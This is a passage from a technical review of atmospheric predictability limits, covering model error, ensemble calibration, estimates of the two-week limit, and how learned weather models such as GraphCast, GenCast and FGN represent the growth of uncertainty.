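For example, suppose the true rule is x → 2x + 0.005 mod 1, but the forecaster uses the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1. After n steps, the model is behind the truth by 0.005(2ⁿ − 1). As before, the instrument gives a range for the starting state, and the forecaster reports the middle 90% of the states possible under the model.

| Step | Coverage, starting range 0.001 wide | Starting range 0.02 wide | Starting range 0.1 wide |
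|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 0% | 83% | 90% |
| 2 | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| 5 | 0% | 71% | about 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The forecaster with the most precise instrument has the worst coverage. When the starting range is 0.001, the intervals miss every outcome from step 1 to step 8, because the model's error is five times as large as the range and both grow at the same rate. The same model error does not reduce coverage when the starting range is 0.1.

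Yet this system is structurally stable. A model run that starts 0.005 ahead of the truth stays exactly 0.005 ahead forever, so it can shadow the truth indefinitely if the permitted distance is 0.005, but fails after one step if the permitted distance is 0.001. Structural stability only guarantees that a run from some nearby start would shadow the truth, which doesn't help a forecaster whose ensemble is too narrow to include that start.

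The same explanation fits the pond. An error of 0.005 that doubles each week grows to span the range from 0 to 1 in 7.6 weeks, which is about when the two distributions separated. The true distribution was still informative at week eight, after widening about 256-fold at the average rate, so the ensemble probably started no more than a few thousandths wide. The ensemble represented the uncertainty in the observations but left out a model error at least similar in size.

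### Trajectories and long-run statistics

The dispute so far concerns forecasts that still depend on the starting state. By step 20, forecasts from both versions of the doubling map no longer depend on it and give the same uniform distribution. Frigg and colleagues found something similar in their pond example, where the two distributions looked alike again at weeks 16 and 32 and resembled the long-run distribution of the logistic map. A forecaster who needed only the long-run distribution could have used the wrong model safely.

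They warn that this needn't happen elsewhere, and the logistic map partly supports this. Replacing the 4 in its formula with 3.9603 changes each step by at most 0.01, only twice the error in the pond. The original map's values keep moving over the whole range, but the new map's eventually settle into a cycle of four, near 0.50, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.15. A small structural error has completely changed the long-run distribution. However, random jolts of a thousandth per step would keep knocking the state out of this cycle. Natural systems are constantly jolted like this, so such an abrupt change is a weaker threat to climate statistics than the equations alone suggest. A gradual bias in the long-run average is a more ordinary danger and can arise without chaos.

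### When a record of coverage helps

When people make a forecast every week, they can check its probabilities against past outcomes. Frigg and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about such forecasts when they say that, in the pond, nobody without access to the truth could tell when the probabilities had gone wrong. The casino's losses were a record of bad forecasts. A forecaster who had compared a few hundred earlier forecasts with the outcomes would have seen the problem before the casino opened, and could have corrected the odds for each lead time. In the doubling map, the first few one-step forecasts would show the fault and its size. Frigg and colleagues allow in a footnote that such a check may be possible in recurrent systems, which return close to their earlier states.

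The atmosphere as a whole does not return to an earlier state in this way. Smith gives its estimated recurrence time as longer than the expected lifetime of the universe, so nobody can learn a model's error at today's state by checking the last time that state occurred. Weather centres instead group forecasts that share a season, a region or a stated probability. The record of these forecasts supports a claim about the group, assuming the model's faults today resemble its faults on the other days in the group.

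Forty-two hours before a severe storm crossed France on 26 December 1999, about 20% of the 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble forecast contained a storm, while the two single forecasts gave little sign of one. Smith considered the ensemble much more informative, but knew of no way to turn it into a reliable probability. A record of past forecasts could supply one by showing how often storms followed when a fifth of the members predicted them, but storms that severe are rare. Even with 50 such forecasts, the observed frequency would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

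Past performance does not settle the dispute over ensemble probabilities when a forecast cannot be repeated. UKCP09, a set of British climate projections published in 2009, gave probabilities for the rest of the century on a 5 km grid, including for the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. There are no earlier 70-year forecasts to score, and because the climate is changing, good coverage of past decades would be only indirect evidence. In *Escape from model land* (2019), Thompson and Smith argued that decisions are more robust when based on the best estimate of real-world quantities than on the optimal answer inside an imperfect simulation. To give an honest interval, the forecaster then has to add an allowance for model error and justify its size by argument.

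Frigg and colleagues stress that their objection does not cast doubt on the reality or risks of human-caused climate change, for which basic physics and observations provide evidence. They also accept that the difficulty depends on how detailed a forecast is. A model can be a sound guide to a system's general behaviour even when the probability it gives for a small range of values at one place and date is worthless.

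## 2008 to 2026: the two-week limit measured again

Model errors make the atmosphere look less predictable than it is, so researchers measuring the atmosphere's own limit usually assume a perfect model. They run twin experiments like those of the 1960s, in which one model run represents the real weather and a second run of the same model, started from almost identical conditions, represents the forecast. These experiments estimate the intrinsic limit, the lead time beyond which even a near-perfect model and near-perfect observations would not help. The practical limit, the lead time at which today's forecasts lose their skill, is shorter.

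Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather predictability has a finite limit because errors spread from the smallest eddies to the largest weather patterns. For decades, no global model had a grid fine enough to simulate even a thunderstorm, so nobody could observe this spread in a global simulation.

### Global models with thunderstorms in them

Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, ran a global model with grid points 4 km apart twice, from starting states that differed only by a tiny disturbance. For the first two days the difference grew mostly in thunderstorms and other small systems, much as turbulence theory predicts for a −5/3 spectrum. From then to about day 13 it grew with the highs and lows of the middle latitudes, and behaved more like errors in a −3 spectrum. Judt put the average predictability limit for the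 lower atmosphere at two to three weeks.

Judt (2020) compared predictability across regions. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, summarise this and related work as showing that errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, describes simulations by Garny (2025) in which the air between 50 and 120 km up was somewhat less predictable than the air below, because small waves grow quickly there. The longest predictability limit she found was about three weeks.

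In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two models, ECMWF's with a 9 km grid and a new American one with a 3 km grid. They found that mid-latitude forecasts were skilful for about ten days, and that cutting the starting error to a tenth of its present size would extend this by as much as five days. Fuqing Zhang said in a Penn State news release, *Predictability limit*, that the study "demonstrates conclusively there is a limit". However, the study rests on few cases, as a figure reproduced in WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* uses only three winter and three summer start dates.

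In ordinary chaos, if errors double every day and a half, cutting the initial error tenfold also adds five days, so a five-day gain alone can't establish a limit on predictability. Testing for a limit requires cutting the error again and seeing whether the gain shrinks.

In 2022, Tobias Selz, Michael Riemer and George Craig took twelve real weather situations and reduced the estimated starting error in steps, from today's level to a thousandth of it. This extended predictability by four to five days in total, nearly all from the first 90% reduction. Under ordinary chaos, each of the two further tenfold cuts would have added about as much as the first. Hakim and colleagues put the resulting limit at about 17 days, five days more than ECMWF's current model achieves. Selz and colleagues estimated that forecasters could reach it in 40 to 50 years at the recent rate of improvement.

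This is the best evidence for a ceiling, but the ceiling depends partly on how the model represents convection. The model's grid of about 40 km was too coarse to simulate thunderstorms, so Selz and colleagues added a formula that inserts convection at random. With a non-random formula, forecasts from very small starting errors stayed predictable 5 to 10% longer.

Some published limits depend on the starting error the researcher chose. In *The Limit of Tropical Cyclone Track Predictabilities*, Zhou (2026) fitted a logistic curve to errors in the forecast positions of tropical cyclones. Zhou assumed a starting error of 1 km and set the largest acceptable error to that of five-day forecasts for the western North Pacific in 2021. This gave limits of 13.7 days there and 15.5 days in the Atlantic. Small errors grow exponentially under the logistic law, so a starting error of 100 metres would lengthen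 both limits.

### Butterflies and large-scale errors

In 2014 Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich argued that butterflies have no practical importance for weather forecasts. They built on Lorenz's finding that, with a −5/3 spectrum, an error of a given absolute size degrades a forecast about equally at any scale. If the −5/3 slope held from 1 metre to 1,000 km, the largest scale would have 10,000 times the energy of the smallest. Getting every metre-wide eddy completely wrong would then degrade the forecast no more than a 1% error in the winds of a 1,000 km weather system, and no observing network measures those winds that well.

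Durran and Gingrich also compared an updated version of Lorenz's model with detailed ensemble forecasts of two winter storms. The model reproduced the growth of the ensembles' spread fairly well, and most of the starting error in those ensembles was in the longest waves. Forecasters have predicted some storms well before they formed, with no data on features the size of the storms. This makes sense if the large-scale flow mostly determines where storms develop.

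The two sides expect errors to grow in different ways. *Upscale versus "Up-Amplitude" Growth of Forecast-Error Spectra* (Rotunno et al., 2022) contrasts errors that spread from small scales to larger ones with errors that grow in amplitude without first spreading to larger scales. If a forecast starts with errors in the large-scale patterns, those errors can grow without waiting for small-scale errors to reach them.

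Tim Palmer's defence of the butterfly concerns what happens as forecasters keep improving their models. In a May 2024 article in *Physics Today*, a magazine published by AIP, he imagines a model that gives accurate forecasts for seven days, and a new computer that halves the size of its grid boxes. Errors at the newly resolved scales grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the better model gains only half as much time as before, or three and a half days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and an endless series of improvements gives

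7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

These figures are only an illustration. By Lorenz's 1969 table, halving the grid boxes of a modern model would gain far less.

Selz and colleagues' experiment supports both arguments, each for a different size of starting error. With today's starting errors, growth begins in the large-scale flow, and the spread of errors from small scales to larger ones is unimportant on average. Once starting errors are cut by 90%, rapid error growth in clouds dominates and further cuts bring little benefit. Durran and Gingrich are therefore right that large-scale errors limit forecasts now, and Palmer is probably right that small-scale errors would eventually do so. For the width of next week's forecast interval, the large-scale errors matter more.

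### When has a forecast stopped being useful?

Estimates of the limit also differ because researchers define it differently. According to Li et al., most studies use the lead time at which the error passes 95% of its saturation value, while some use 71%, the error level of a climatological forecast. Weather centres often use the anomaly correlation, the correlation between forecast and actual departures from climatology, and call a forecast useful while this stays above 0.6.

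The predictability limit depends heavily on how it is defined, even when errors grow in the same way. The table applies five definitions to the earlier example of logistic growth, in which errors start at 5% of saturation and at first double every two days. It assumes Gaussian errors and a large, perfect ensemble.

| Forecast stops being useful when | Limit |
|---|---|
| Anomaly correlation of a single run falls to 0.6 | 10.0 days |
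| Error of a single run reaches 71% of saturation | 10.9 days |
| Anomaly correlation of the ensemble mean falls to 0.6 | 12.4 days |
| Error of a single run reaches 95% of saturation | 16.8 days |
| CRPS of the ensemble is only 1% better than climatology's | 21.5 days |

In ECMWF's *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (2015), Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher used a definition like the one in the last row. Using a year of ECMWF's monthly ensemble forecasts, they measured how many days ahead the forecasts still beat the climatological distribution on the CRPS. The limit was 16 to 23 days for instantaneous values at single grid points and considerably longer for averages over time or over a region.

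These were real forecasts, made with a faulty model and ordinary observations, yet some remained useful beyond the 17-day intrinsic limit. The two results are compatible because an ensemble can still shift the odds slightly when no single member is useful. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza et al.) also lists the addition of ocean processes among the reasons for better long-range forecasts. Sea temperatures change slowly, so they can help predict the weather after the atmosphere's starting state has stopped mattering. The intrinsic limit applies only to what can be predicted from that starting state, so it doesn't cover the ocean's contribution.

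Predictability may have no sharp limit if the measure is sensitive enough. *Limits, Variability, and General Behavior of Statistical Predictability of the Midlatitude Atmosphere* (Kleeman, 2008) used information theory to measure predictability in very large ensembles run with a coarse global model. Predictability fell almost linearly between days 3 and 25, then exponentially from day 30 to day 45. Because an exponential decay never reaches zero, the apparent limit depends on how small a difference the researcher can detect. *Recent Advances in Predictability and Prediction* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2024) cites several published experiments in which errors took more than two weeks to saturate, including one in which they took about 100 days.

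### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states, close to the observed ones, from which a model would follow the real weather for much longer than two weeks. Their model was GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. They used a small version with a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator), trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

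A computer can trace any error in a neural network's output back to the numbers that went in. Vonich and Hakim used this to improve each starting state in small steps:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state.
2. Compare every six-hourly step with the weather that ERA5 shows actually followed, and average the squared errors over times, places and variables.
3. Calculate how that average would respond to a small change in each starting number.
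4. Nudge all the starting numbers in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and carry on from the improved state.

GraphCast requires two starting states six hours apart, which together contain about eleven million numbers that the procedure can adjust. Gradually lengthening the forecast makes the search easier, because a long forecast's error depends on the starting numbers in a very complicated way.

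Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two on each day of 2020, using the following 14 days of weather. Ten days ahead, the mean squared error was 86% lower on average than in forecasts from the unaltered ERA5 states. The smallest improvement was 77%, so the method never failed. (The root-mean-square error falls by less, about 63%.)

Because longer periods needed finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers could represent, Vonich and Hakim repeated 61 cases with 64-bit numbers and 32 days of later weather. The errors at day 15 were about as large as those of ordinary GraphCast forecasts at day 5. The anomaly correlation for 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33 days.

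They ruled out several simple explanations for the improvement. The optimised forecasts weren't just smoother, which alone would have lowered the squared error. Twelve cases using NASA's MERRA-2, a different reconstruction of past weather, improved by as much or slightly more. The adjustments were about as large as normal analysis errors, typically around 5 metres in the 500-hectopascal height. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and separate evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every forecast's starting conditions improved forecasts by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each date.

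The procedure used the real weather up to day 32 to choose the start, so skill at day 33 almost entirely measures how well GraphCast can be fitted to weather that is already known. In the 14-day experiment, errors began to grow at the ordinary rate as soon as the 14 days ended, and caught up with those of the unaltered forecasts near day 30. Within the fitting period, the squared error doubled only every 5.8 days, slower than its natural rate, because the optimisation was holding it down. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from slightly different starts without optimising, the difference doubled about once a day.

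They proved that some starting states give skilful forecasts beyond two weeks. They think this counts against a two-week limit, since the usual theory implies that no starting state should. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

The doubling map shows that a model can follow the truth indefinitely from an adjusted starting value, even when no one could have forecast that far ahead. Suppose the true system also gets a random kick of up to 0.005 in either direction at each step, which the model leaves out. Someone who knows the exact starting value still can't forecast more than about seven steps ahead, because by then the kicks could have carried the state anywhere on the circle. Once the kicks are known, they can correct the starting value by adding half the first kick, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third and so on. This changes the starting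 value by at most 0.005, and the model then stays within 0.005 of the truth at every step.

So a starting state that gives an accurate forecast can exist even when nobody could have identified it in advance. In a chaotic system, a tiny change at the start has a large effect later, so it can offset a disturbance that hasn't happened yet. Nobody has shown how much of GraphCast's improvement arises in this way. But if disturbances from thunderstorms did reach the large scales within two weeks, choosing the starting state in hindsight could have compensated for some of them.

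An optimised start can also compensate for the model's faults. If every kick is the same, the example becomes the wrong doubling map from the dispute over imperfect models, in which a run that started 0.005 ahead of the truth stayed exactly that far ahead. Hakim and colleagues themselves suggest that the optimised forecasts are shadowing trajectories. If so, the best start for GraphCast differs from the true state of the atmosphere partly because it offsets GraphCast's errors.

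To test this, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design, from all 732 optimised states. The improvement peaked at day 4, when the optimised states reduced its error by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast at that lead time. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The improvement was smaller partly because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states, does not use vertical wind or rainfall, and has a finer grid, so Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate. However, both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some faults, in which case even the 21% overstates how much the analysis improved.

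The larger sample changed their interpretation. In 2024 they had optimised a single case, the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, and Pangu-Weather improved about as much as GraphCast, which they took as a sign that model error was not critical. They now say the adjustments partly improve the analysis and partly correct for GraphCast's errors, in unknown proportions.

Vonich and Hakim also considered whether the method exploits quirks of the network, much as changing a few pixels can make an image classifier fail. They think this unlikely, because the adjustments have a sensible physical structure and ten times as many rounds of optimisation made no appreciable difference. In *30-day forecast?*, a news story in *Science* (Voosen, 2025), outside experts urged caution about the adjustments. Vonich and Hakim agree that they have no way to find the adjusted states in real time. Until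 someone does, the result gives forecasters no reason to narrow an interval, because they can base it only on what they know the day they issue it.

### Waiting for the atmosphere's energy to be replaced

In 2026, Zoltan Toth, Wei Zhang and colleagues proposed a far longer limit in *A New Approach to Estimating the Limit of Predictability*, without addressing how small errors grow. They start with an imaginary atmosphere that is closed off from space and whose state is perfectly known. Because its laws are deterministic, it never loses information about that state. The real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, whose quantum properties nobody can know, and this acts as noise. The noise destroys information at the smallest scales first, then gradually at larger ones. They argue that nothing remains to be predicted once incoming energy has replaced all the energy the atmosphere held at the start.

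They calculated this time as 129 ± 7 days from measurements of the atmosphere's total energy and of the radiation entering and leaving at its top. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The air above each square metre holds about 2.5 billion joules, mostly as heat, and the Earth sends about 240 watts per square metre back to space. At that rate, replacing the energy takes about 120 days.

In the paper, skilful forecasts could extend to day 71 at most, not day 129. It divides the time beyond today's 14 days into two roughly equal parts. Skilful forecasts could gain up to 57 days, and the other 57 days would have skill just below the level detectable in today's forecasts. *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours* (Adrien, 2026), a French news article, distinguishes day 71 from day 129. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* quotes Toth giving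 129 days as the furthest that skilful forecasts could reach.

Toth told Physics World that the equivalence between energy turnover and the limit of predictability was "a conceptual realization, which came to us intuitively". The equivalence needs more support than intuition, because energy and information don't have to disappear together. A memory chip keeps its contents while the electrical energy in it is replaced many times. Energy also doesn't leave the atmosphere in the order it arrived, and if new energy mixes evenly with old, 37% of the original is still there after one turnover time.

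Information can also disappear much sooner than the energy. *Statistical predictability in two-dimensional turbulence* reports simulations in which energy moved from small eddies to large ones, and errors moved up through the scales about four times as fast. That ratio may not apply to the atmosphere, but if it did, 129 days would become about 32. For three-dimensional turbulence, *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) relates the predictability limit to the turnover time of the largest eddies. In weather systems that turnover takes days, and it is unrelated to how long sunlight takes to replace the heat in the air.

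The result also depends on which energy one counts. Nearly all of the 2.5 billion joules is heat that the air would contain in any weather. The winds hold only about 1.2 million joules per square metre, and friction removes about 2 watts per square metre, so their energy is replaced in about a week. A weather forecast mostly describes the pattern of winds and temperature differences, so it is unclear why the total heat content should set the limit.

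Toth fairly objects that earlier studies had to assume how errors behave when they are too small to observe or simulate, and that these assumptions are "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". Selz and colleagues' random convection is an example. But his own argument replaces them with an assumption that has less evidence behind it. The figure of 129 days could still be correct as an upper bound on the true limit.

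The limits in the table below answer different questions, so their average would mean nothing.

| Source | Method | Definition of the limit | Main assumption | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judt (2018 and 2020) | Twin runs of a 4 km global model | Errors level off | The model is perfect | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Starting errors cut to a tenth in two fine-grained models | Mid-latitude forecasts lose skill | The model is nearly perfect | About 15 days |
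| Selz and colleagues (2022) | Starting errors cut in steps to a thousandth | Better starts stop helping | The model is perfect and its random convection realistic | About 17 days |
| Zhou | Logistic curve fitted to cyclone track errors | Error passes a fixed tolerance | Starting positions are right to within 1 km | 13.7 and 15.5 days |
| ECMWF (Buizza and Leutbecher) | A year of real ensemble forecasts | CRPS no better than climatology's | Present-day model and observations | 16 to 23 days at grid points |
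| Kleeman | Very large ensembles in a coarse model | Forecast distribution matches climatology | The model is perfect | No sharp end, exponential tail at 30 to 45 days |
| Vonich and Hakim | Starts optimised through GraphCast | Anomaly correlation below 0.6, or not significant | The later weather is already known | 27.5 days, or 33 |
| Toth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Energy content divided by radiation | All the energy has been replaced | Information lasts only as long as the energy | 71 days for skilful forecasts, 129 ± 7 for any trace |

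## 2018 to 2026: learned models and whether their uncertainty grows as it should

GraphCast, the network that Vonich and Hakim fitted to a month of known weather, contains no equations for the atmosphere. Like other learned models, it is a neural network trained to predict later states of the weather from earlier ones. This training improves forecast accuracy but does not guarantee that small errors will grow at a realistic speed. If they don't, an ensemble run on the network may have the wrong spread, and a predictability limit measured with it may be wrong. Both problems are easier to see in small systems, where researchers know the true equations.

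### Small chaotic systems

In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues at the University of Maryland used reservoir computing to predict solutions of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic and describes flickering flame fronts. A reservoir is a large network with fixed, random connections. Training adjusts only a final linear step that turns the reservoir's state into a prediction (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *ChaosNexus*). To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The group's forecasts, made from data alone, stayed close to the true solution for about eight Lyapunov times.

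Results like this are usually stated as a valid prediction time, the time when the forecast error, divided by the typical size of the system's variations, first passes a threshold such as 0.4. If errors grow at the steady rate λ, they grow by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, over eight Lyapunov times. The network then performs as if it had perfect equations and a starting error of about 0.0001.

The valid prediction time does not measure calibration, because researchers can calculate it from a single predicted path with no stated range. Two forecasters using the same network could get the same valid prediction time even if one gave a range of ±1% and the other ±50%. It is also usually an average over many starting points, so it does not show how much the horizon varies between them, which is about threefold in Lorenz's equations.

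Developers have since moved from training one network per system to pretraining one network on thousands. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on about 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems, and it can forecast a new system from a stretch of its data without further training. They tested it on 9,300 systems outside the training set, measuring its prediction error and how well its long runs reproduced the shape and statistics of each attractor, but these measures do not test stated probabilities.

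Attractor statistics matter for the final width of a forecast interval. An ensemble run on a learned model eventually spreads over the model's attractor, so if that attractor is too large or too small, the long-range intervals will be too wide or too narrow. Some networks' predictions grow without limit, so their intervals never reach a final width. Chandler, in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (2026), describes a remedy from Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis at MIT. They require the learned system to lose energy outside a certain region, which keeps every run bounded but still allows chaos inside that region.

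A network that forecasts well one step ahead can still fail over longer horizons. Fang and Mengaldo (2025), in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, trained four types of network on Lorenz's 1963 system. All four performed similarly one step ahead. When run on their own output, three stayed stable for ten Lyapunov times, but the fourth broke down after about one.

Errors can also grow at the wrong rate in a learned model. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) found that a learned model of Lorenz's 1963 system had a Lyapunov exponent within 1 to 8% of the true one. For the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system, a ring of identical sites often used as a toy atmosphere, an ordinary network's largest exponent was about 3.4 times too high, but a network designed to treat every site alike recovered the exponents well.

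Wang then used each network's exponents to decide when to take new observations, with a fixed number available. In the median run, forecasts exceeded the permitted error 10% of the time with the accurate exponents and 63% of the time with the inflated ones, which led to observations being taken too early and running out.

### Training a network to state its uncertainty

A network can learn a forecast distribution directly if its training uses a proper score. For chaotic systems this can go wrong in ways that Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*, identified. Apart from a constant, the logarithmic score of a Gaussian forecast with mean m and standard deviation σ is

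ln σ + (y − m)²/(2σ²)

The first term penalises wide forecasts and the second penalises misses. When training scores a free run of many steps, the program may calculate σ by multiplying the starting uncertainty by the local growth at each step. In a chaotic network, σ then grows exponentially without limit, while the true distribution stops widening when it reaches the size of the attractor. Training can lower the first term by making the network less chaotic, which Herz and colleagues call "core collapse". They stress that the score itself doesn't cause the problem, since calculating the forecast distribution exactly would not reward a less chaotic network in this way.

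The network may instead learn to treat its own mistakes as random noise, which the paper calls "noise masking". Or it may predict intervals whose width is right on average but unrelated to how unstable the current state is, which the paper calls "blind uncertainty".

Their remedy, KAFFEE, corrects the network's state with each new observation before making and scoring the next forecast. Between observations, the stated uncertainty still grows or shrinks with the network's local error growth. They compared KAFFEE with four alternatives on a noisy 20-variable Lorenz-96 system. The third column below gives the rank correlation between the growth of the stated uncertainty and the true local growth of errors, and the last gives the error in the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents.

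| Training method | CRPS, a quarter of a Lyapunov time ahead | Agreement with true local growth | Error in summed exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free runs, same widening everywhere | 1.527 | 0 | 4.87 |
| Free runs, widening by local growth | 0.956 | 0.32 | 4.87 |
| Corrected each step, same widening everywhere | 0.569 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Corrected each step, widening by local growth (KAFFEE) | 0.551 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
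| Original network unchanged, only noise levels fitted | 0.545 | 0.28 | 2.77 |

Both networks trained on free runs stopped being chaotic. The method in the third row is more worrying for anyone choosing by average score, because its CRPS is only 3% worse than KAFFEE's even though its widths don't depend on the state of the system. At a quarter of a Lyapunov time, a typical error has grown by only 28%, so the score is unlikely to reveal this fault.

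The last row suggests a simpler approach, learning the dynamics first and then fitting the uncertainty around them. Herz and colleagues found this worked better than KAFFEE on Lorenz's 1963 system, where the original network was already accurate. They also adapted DynaMix, a pretrained chaos model, to 13 new systems. Free-run training made its attractors about 30% worse by their measure. KAFFEE left them almost unchanged and matched the simpler approach on the logarithmic score.

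Yang, Du and Aslett (2026), in *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Framework for Probabilistic Forecasting of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, returned to Epstein's idea of moving a whole distribution forward in time. Their network takes a distribution for each of Lorenz's three variables and predicts the distribution of each a short time later. Each output is a weighted sum of five Gaussians, so it can have more than one peak. The network can use these outputs as its next inputs without running an ensemble.

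The forecasts were compared with a 128-member ensemble that used the true equations, using a logarithmic skill score on which climatology scores zero. When observation errors were 1% of each variable's standard deviation, the ensemble was hard to beat. As the errors rose towards 8%, networks trained on long sequences matched or beat it at almost every lead time.

The networks' input could explain their advantage, even if they didn't model the dynamics better than the equations did. The ensemble started from a simple Gaussian around a noisy observation, while the network received five successive time steps and could use them to reduce the noise. Yang and colleagues give much the same explanation, and note that an ideal starting ensemble would have required too much computation.

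The longest training sequences covered 6.4 time units, or nearly six Lyapunov times. Forecasts from the network trained on these sequences approached climatology at long lead times, as calibrated forecasts should. Networks trained on sequences of 0.8 or 1.6 units did well at first, but their forecasts deteriorated quickly beyond the training length. All the networks forecast each variable separately, so they can't give a correct interval for a combination such as X + Y without further assumptions.

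Wyrod, Chattopadhyay and Venturi (2025), in *Generative forecasting with joint probability models*, use a method closer to Lorenz's search for similar weather states. Their network generates many short, plausible trajectories, from which they select those whose earlier part best matches recent observations. The spread of the final states in the selected trajectories indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Wyrod and colleagues designed this and two related measures to track the size of the error, which is a weaker aim than making 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes.

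### How learned weather ensembles work

The first learned weather models produced a single forecast. Developers have since built ensembles in several ways, which differ in the source of their spread.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. During training, the network learns to remove random noise added to real weather maps. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it in several passes, guided by the two preceding weather states, until it produces a plausible state for 12 hours later. Repeating this process 30 times makes a 15-day forecast, and using different noise produces a different ensemble member.

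ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and Google DeepMind's FGN need only one pass per step. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained FGN by generating two members at a time, x₁ and x₂, and comparing them with the outcome y at every place. The score is a version of the CRPS:

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

This score is zero if the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. The network has to draw its members independently, so if it spreads them very widely, both often land far from the outcome on the same side, which raises the score. If outcomes and members are both Gaussian with the same mean, the average score is lowest when their standard deviations are equal. Training therefore pushes the network towards the right spread.

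FGN's ensemble members differ for two reasons. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, Alet and colleagues trained four separate networks and used each for 14 of the 56 members. They also feed 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network at each six-hour step, which has much the same effect as slightly changing its weights. Because the same 32 numbers apply to the whole globe, the network has to produce weather patterns that vary together rather than unrelated noise at each location. ECMWF similarly adds random terms to its physics-based model, but in FGN training determines how large the variations should be.

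AIFS-ENS also learns from a version of the CRPS, but it receives separate random numbers at each point of an internal grid.

Alet and colleagues tested FGN on forecasts for 2023. The ratio of its spread to its error stayed close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days, while GenCast's was slightly further from 1 during the first five to seven days. FGN's final stage of training covered only eight steps, or two days, so the match between its spread and its error in the second week tests how uncertainty grows in the network.

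*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes the method behind AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble. It reports that the learned ensemble's spread matched its error less closely than the physics-based ensemble's did at the 500-hectopascal level in the northern mid-latitudes.

### Tiny errors that hardly grow

In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig started Pangu-Weather from almost identical weather states and tracked how the differences grew, which ordinary scoring does not test. In physics-based models, such differences grow very fast at first, and this is the main evidence for a finite limit to predictability. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly from the beginning. The group concludes on its University of Munich page that the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

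In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig extended the test to five more learned models. They took samples of ECMWF's estimated starting uncertainty and shrank them to a thousandth of their normal size. For comparison, they ran ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based model, on a 2.5 km grid and on coarser grids. All runs began on 26 June 2021, a day of strong thunderstorms over North America.

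In the ICON runs with the finest grid, the variance of the winds between ensemble members rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Typical wind differences therefore grew about 300-fold, from a thousandth of the initial uncertainty in today's forecasts to nearly a third of it. Growth then slowed, and after two days the differences were doubling about once a day.

Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora had no fast phase. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM had one, but it looked like an artefact. Their early differences were spread over the map as noise, whereas those in ICON appeared where rain was falling. At small scales, the differences in these four models also stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level at which real differences would saturate. The fast growth disappeared from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics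 processors, which wouldn't happen if the growth were physical.

The blurred maps that many learned models produce do not seem to explain why the networks lack fast early error growth. Most of the networks were about as smooth as ICON with an 80 km grid, and ICON still had fast early growth at that resolution. The networks' size and design also made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspected the training data.

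All the models agreed on one important point. After about 48 hours, differences grew at similar rates in every learned model and in ICON.

### Coarse training data

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the missing error growth to what the training data leave out. ERA5, the usual training set, comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and most networks learn from states 6 to 24 hours apart. These data are too coarse to show individual thunderstorms. A network can learn the storms' average effect on large-scale weather without representing the small-scale motions in which tiny errors grow quickly.

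They tested this on a version of the Lorenz-96 system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. The networks all had the same design and minimised the same squared error, but they were trained on different data. Those trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well, and errors of any size grew slowly in their forecasts. In those trained on all the variables at closely spaced times, errors grew quickly at first, and the forecasts were about seven times worse.

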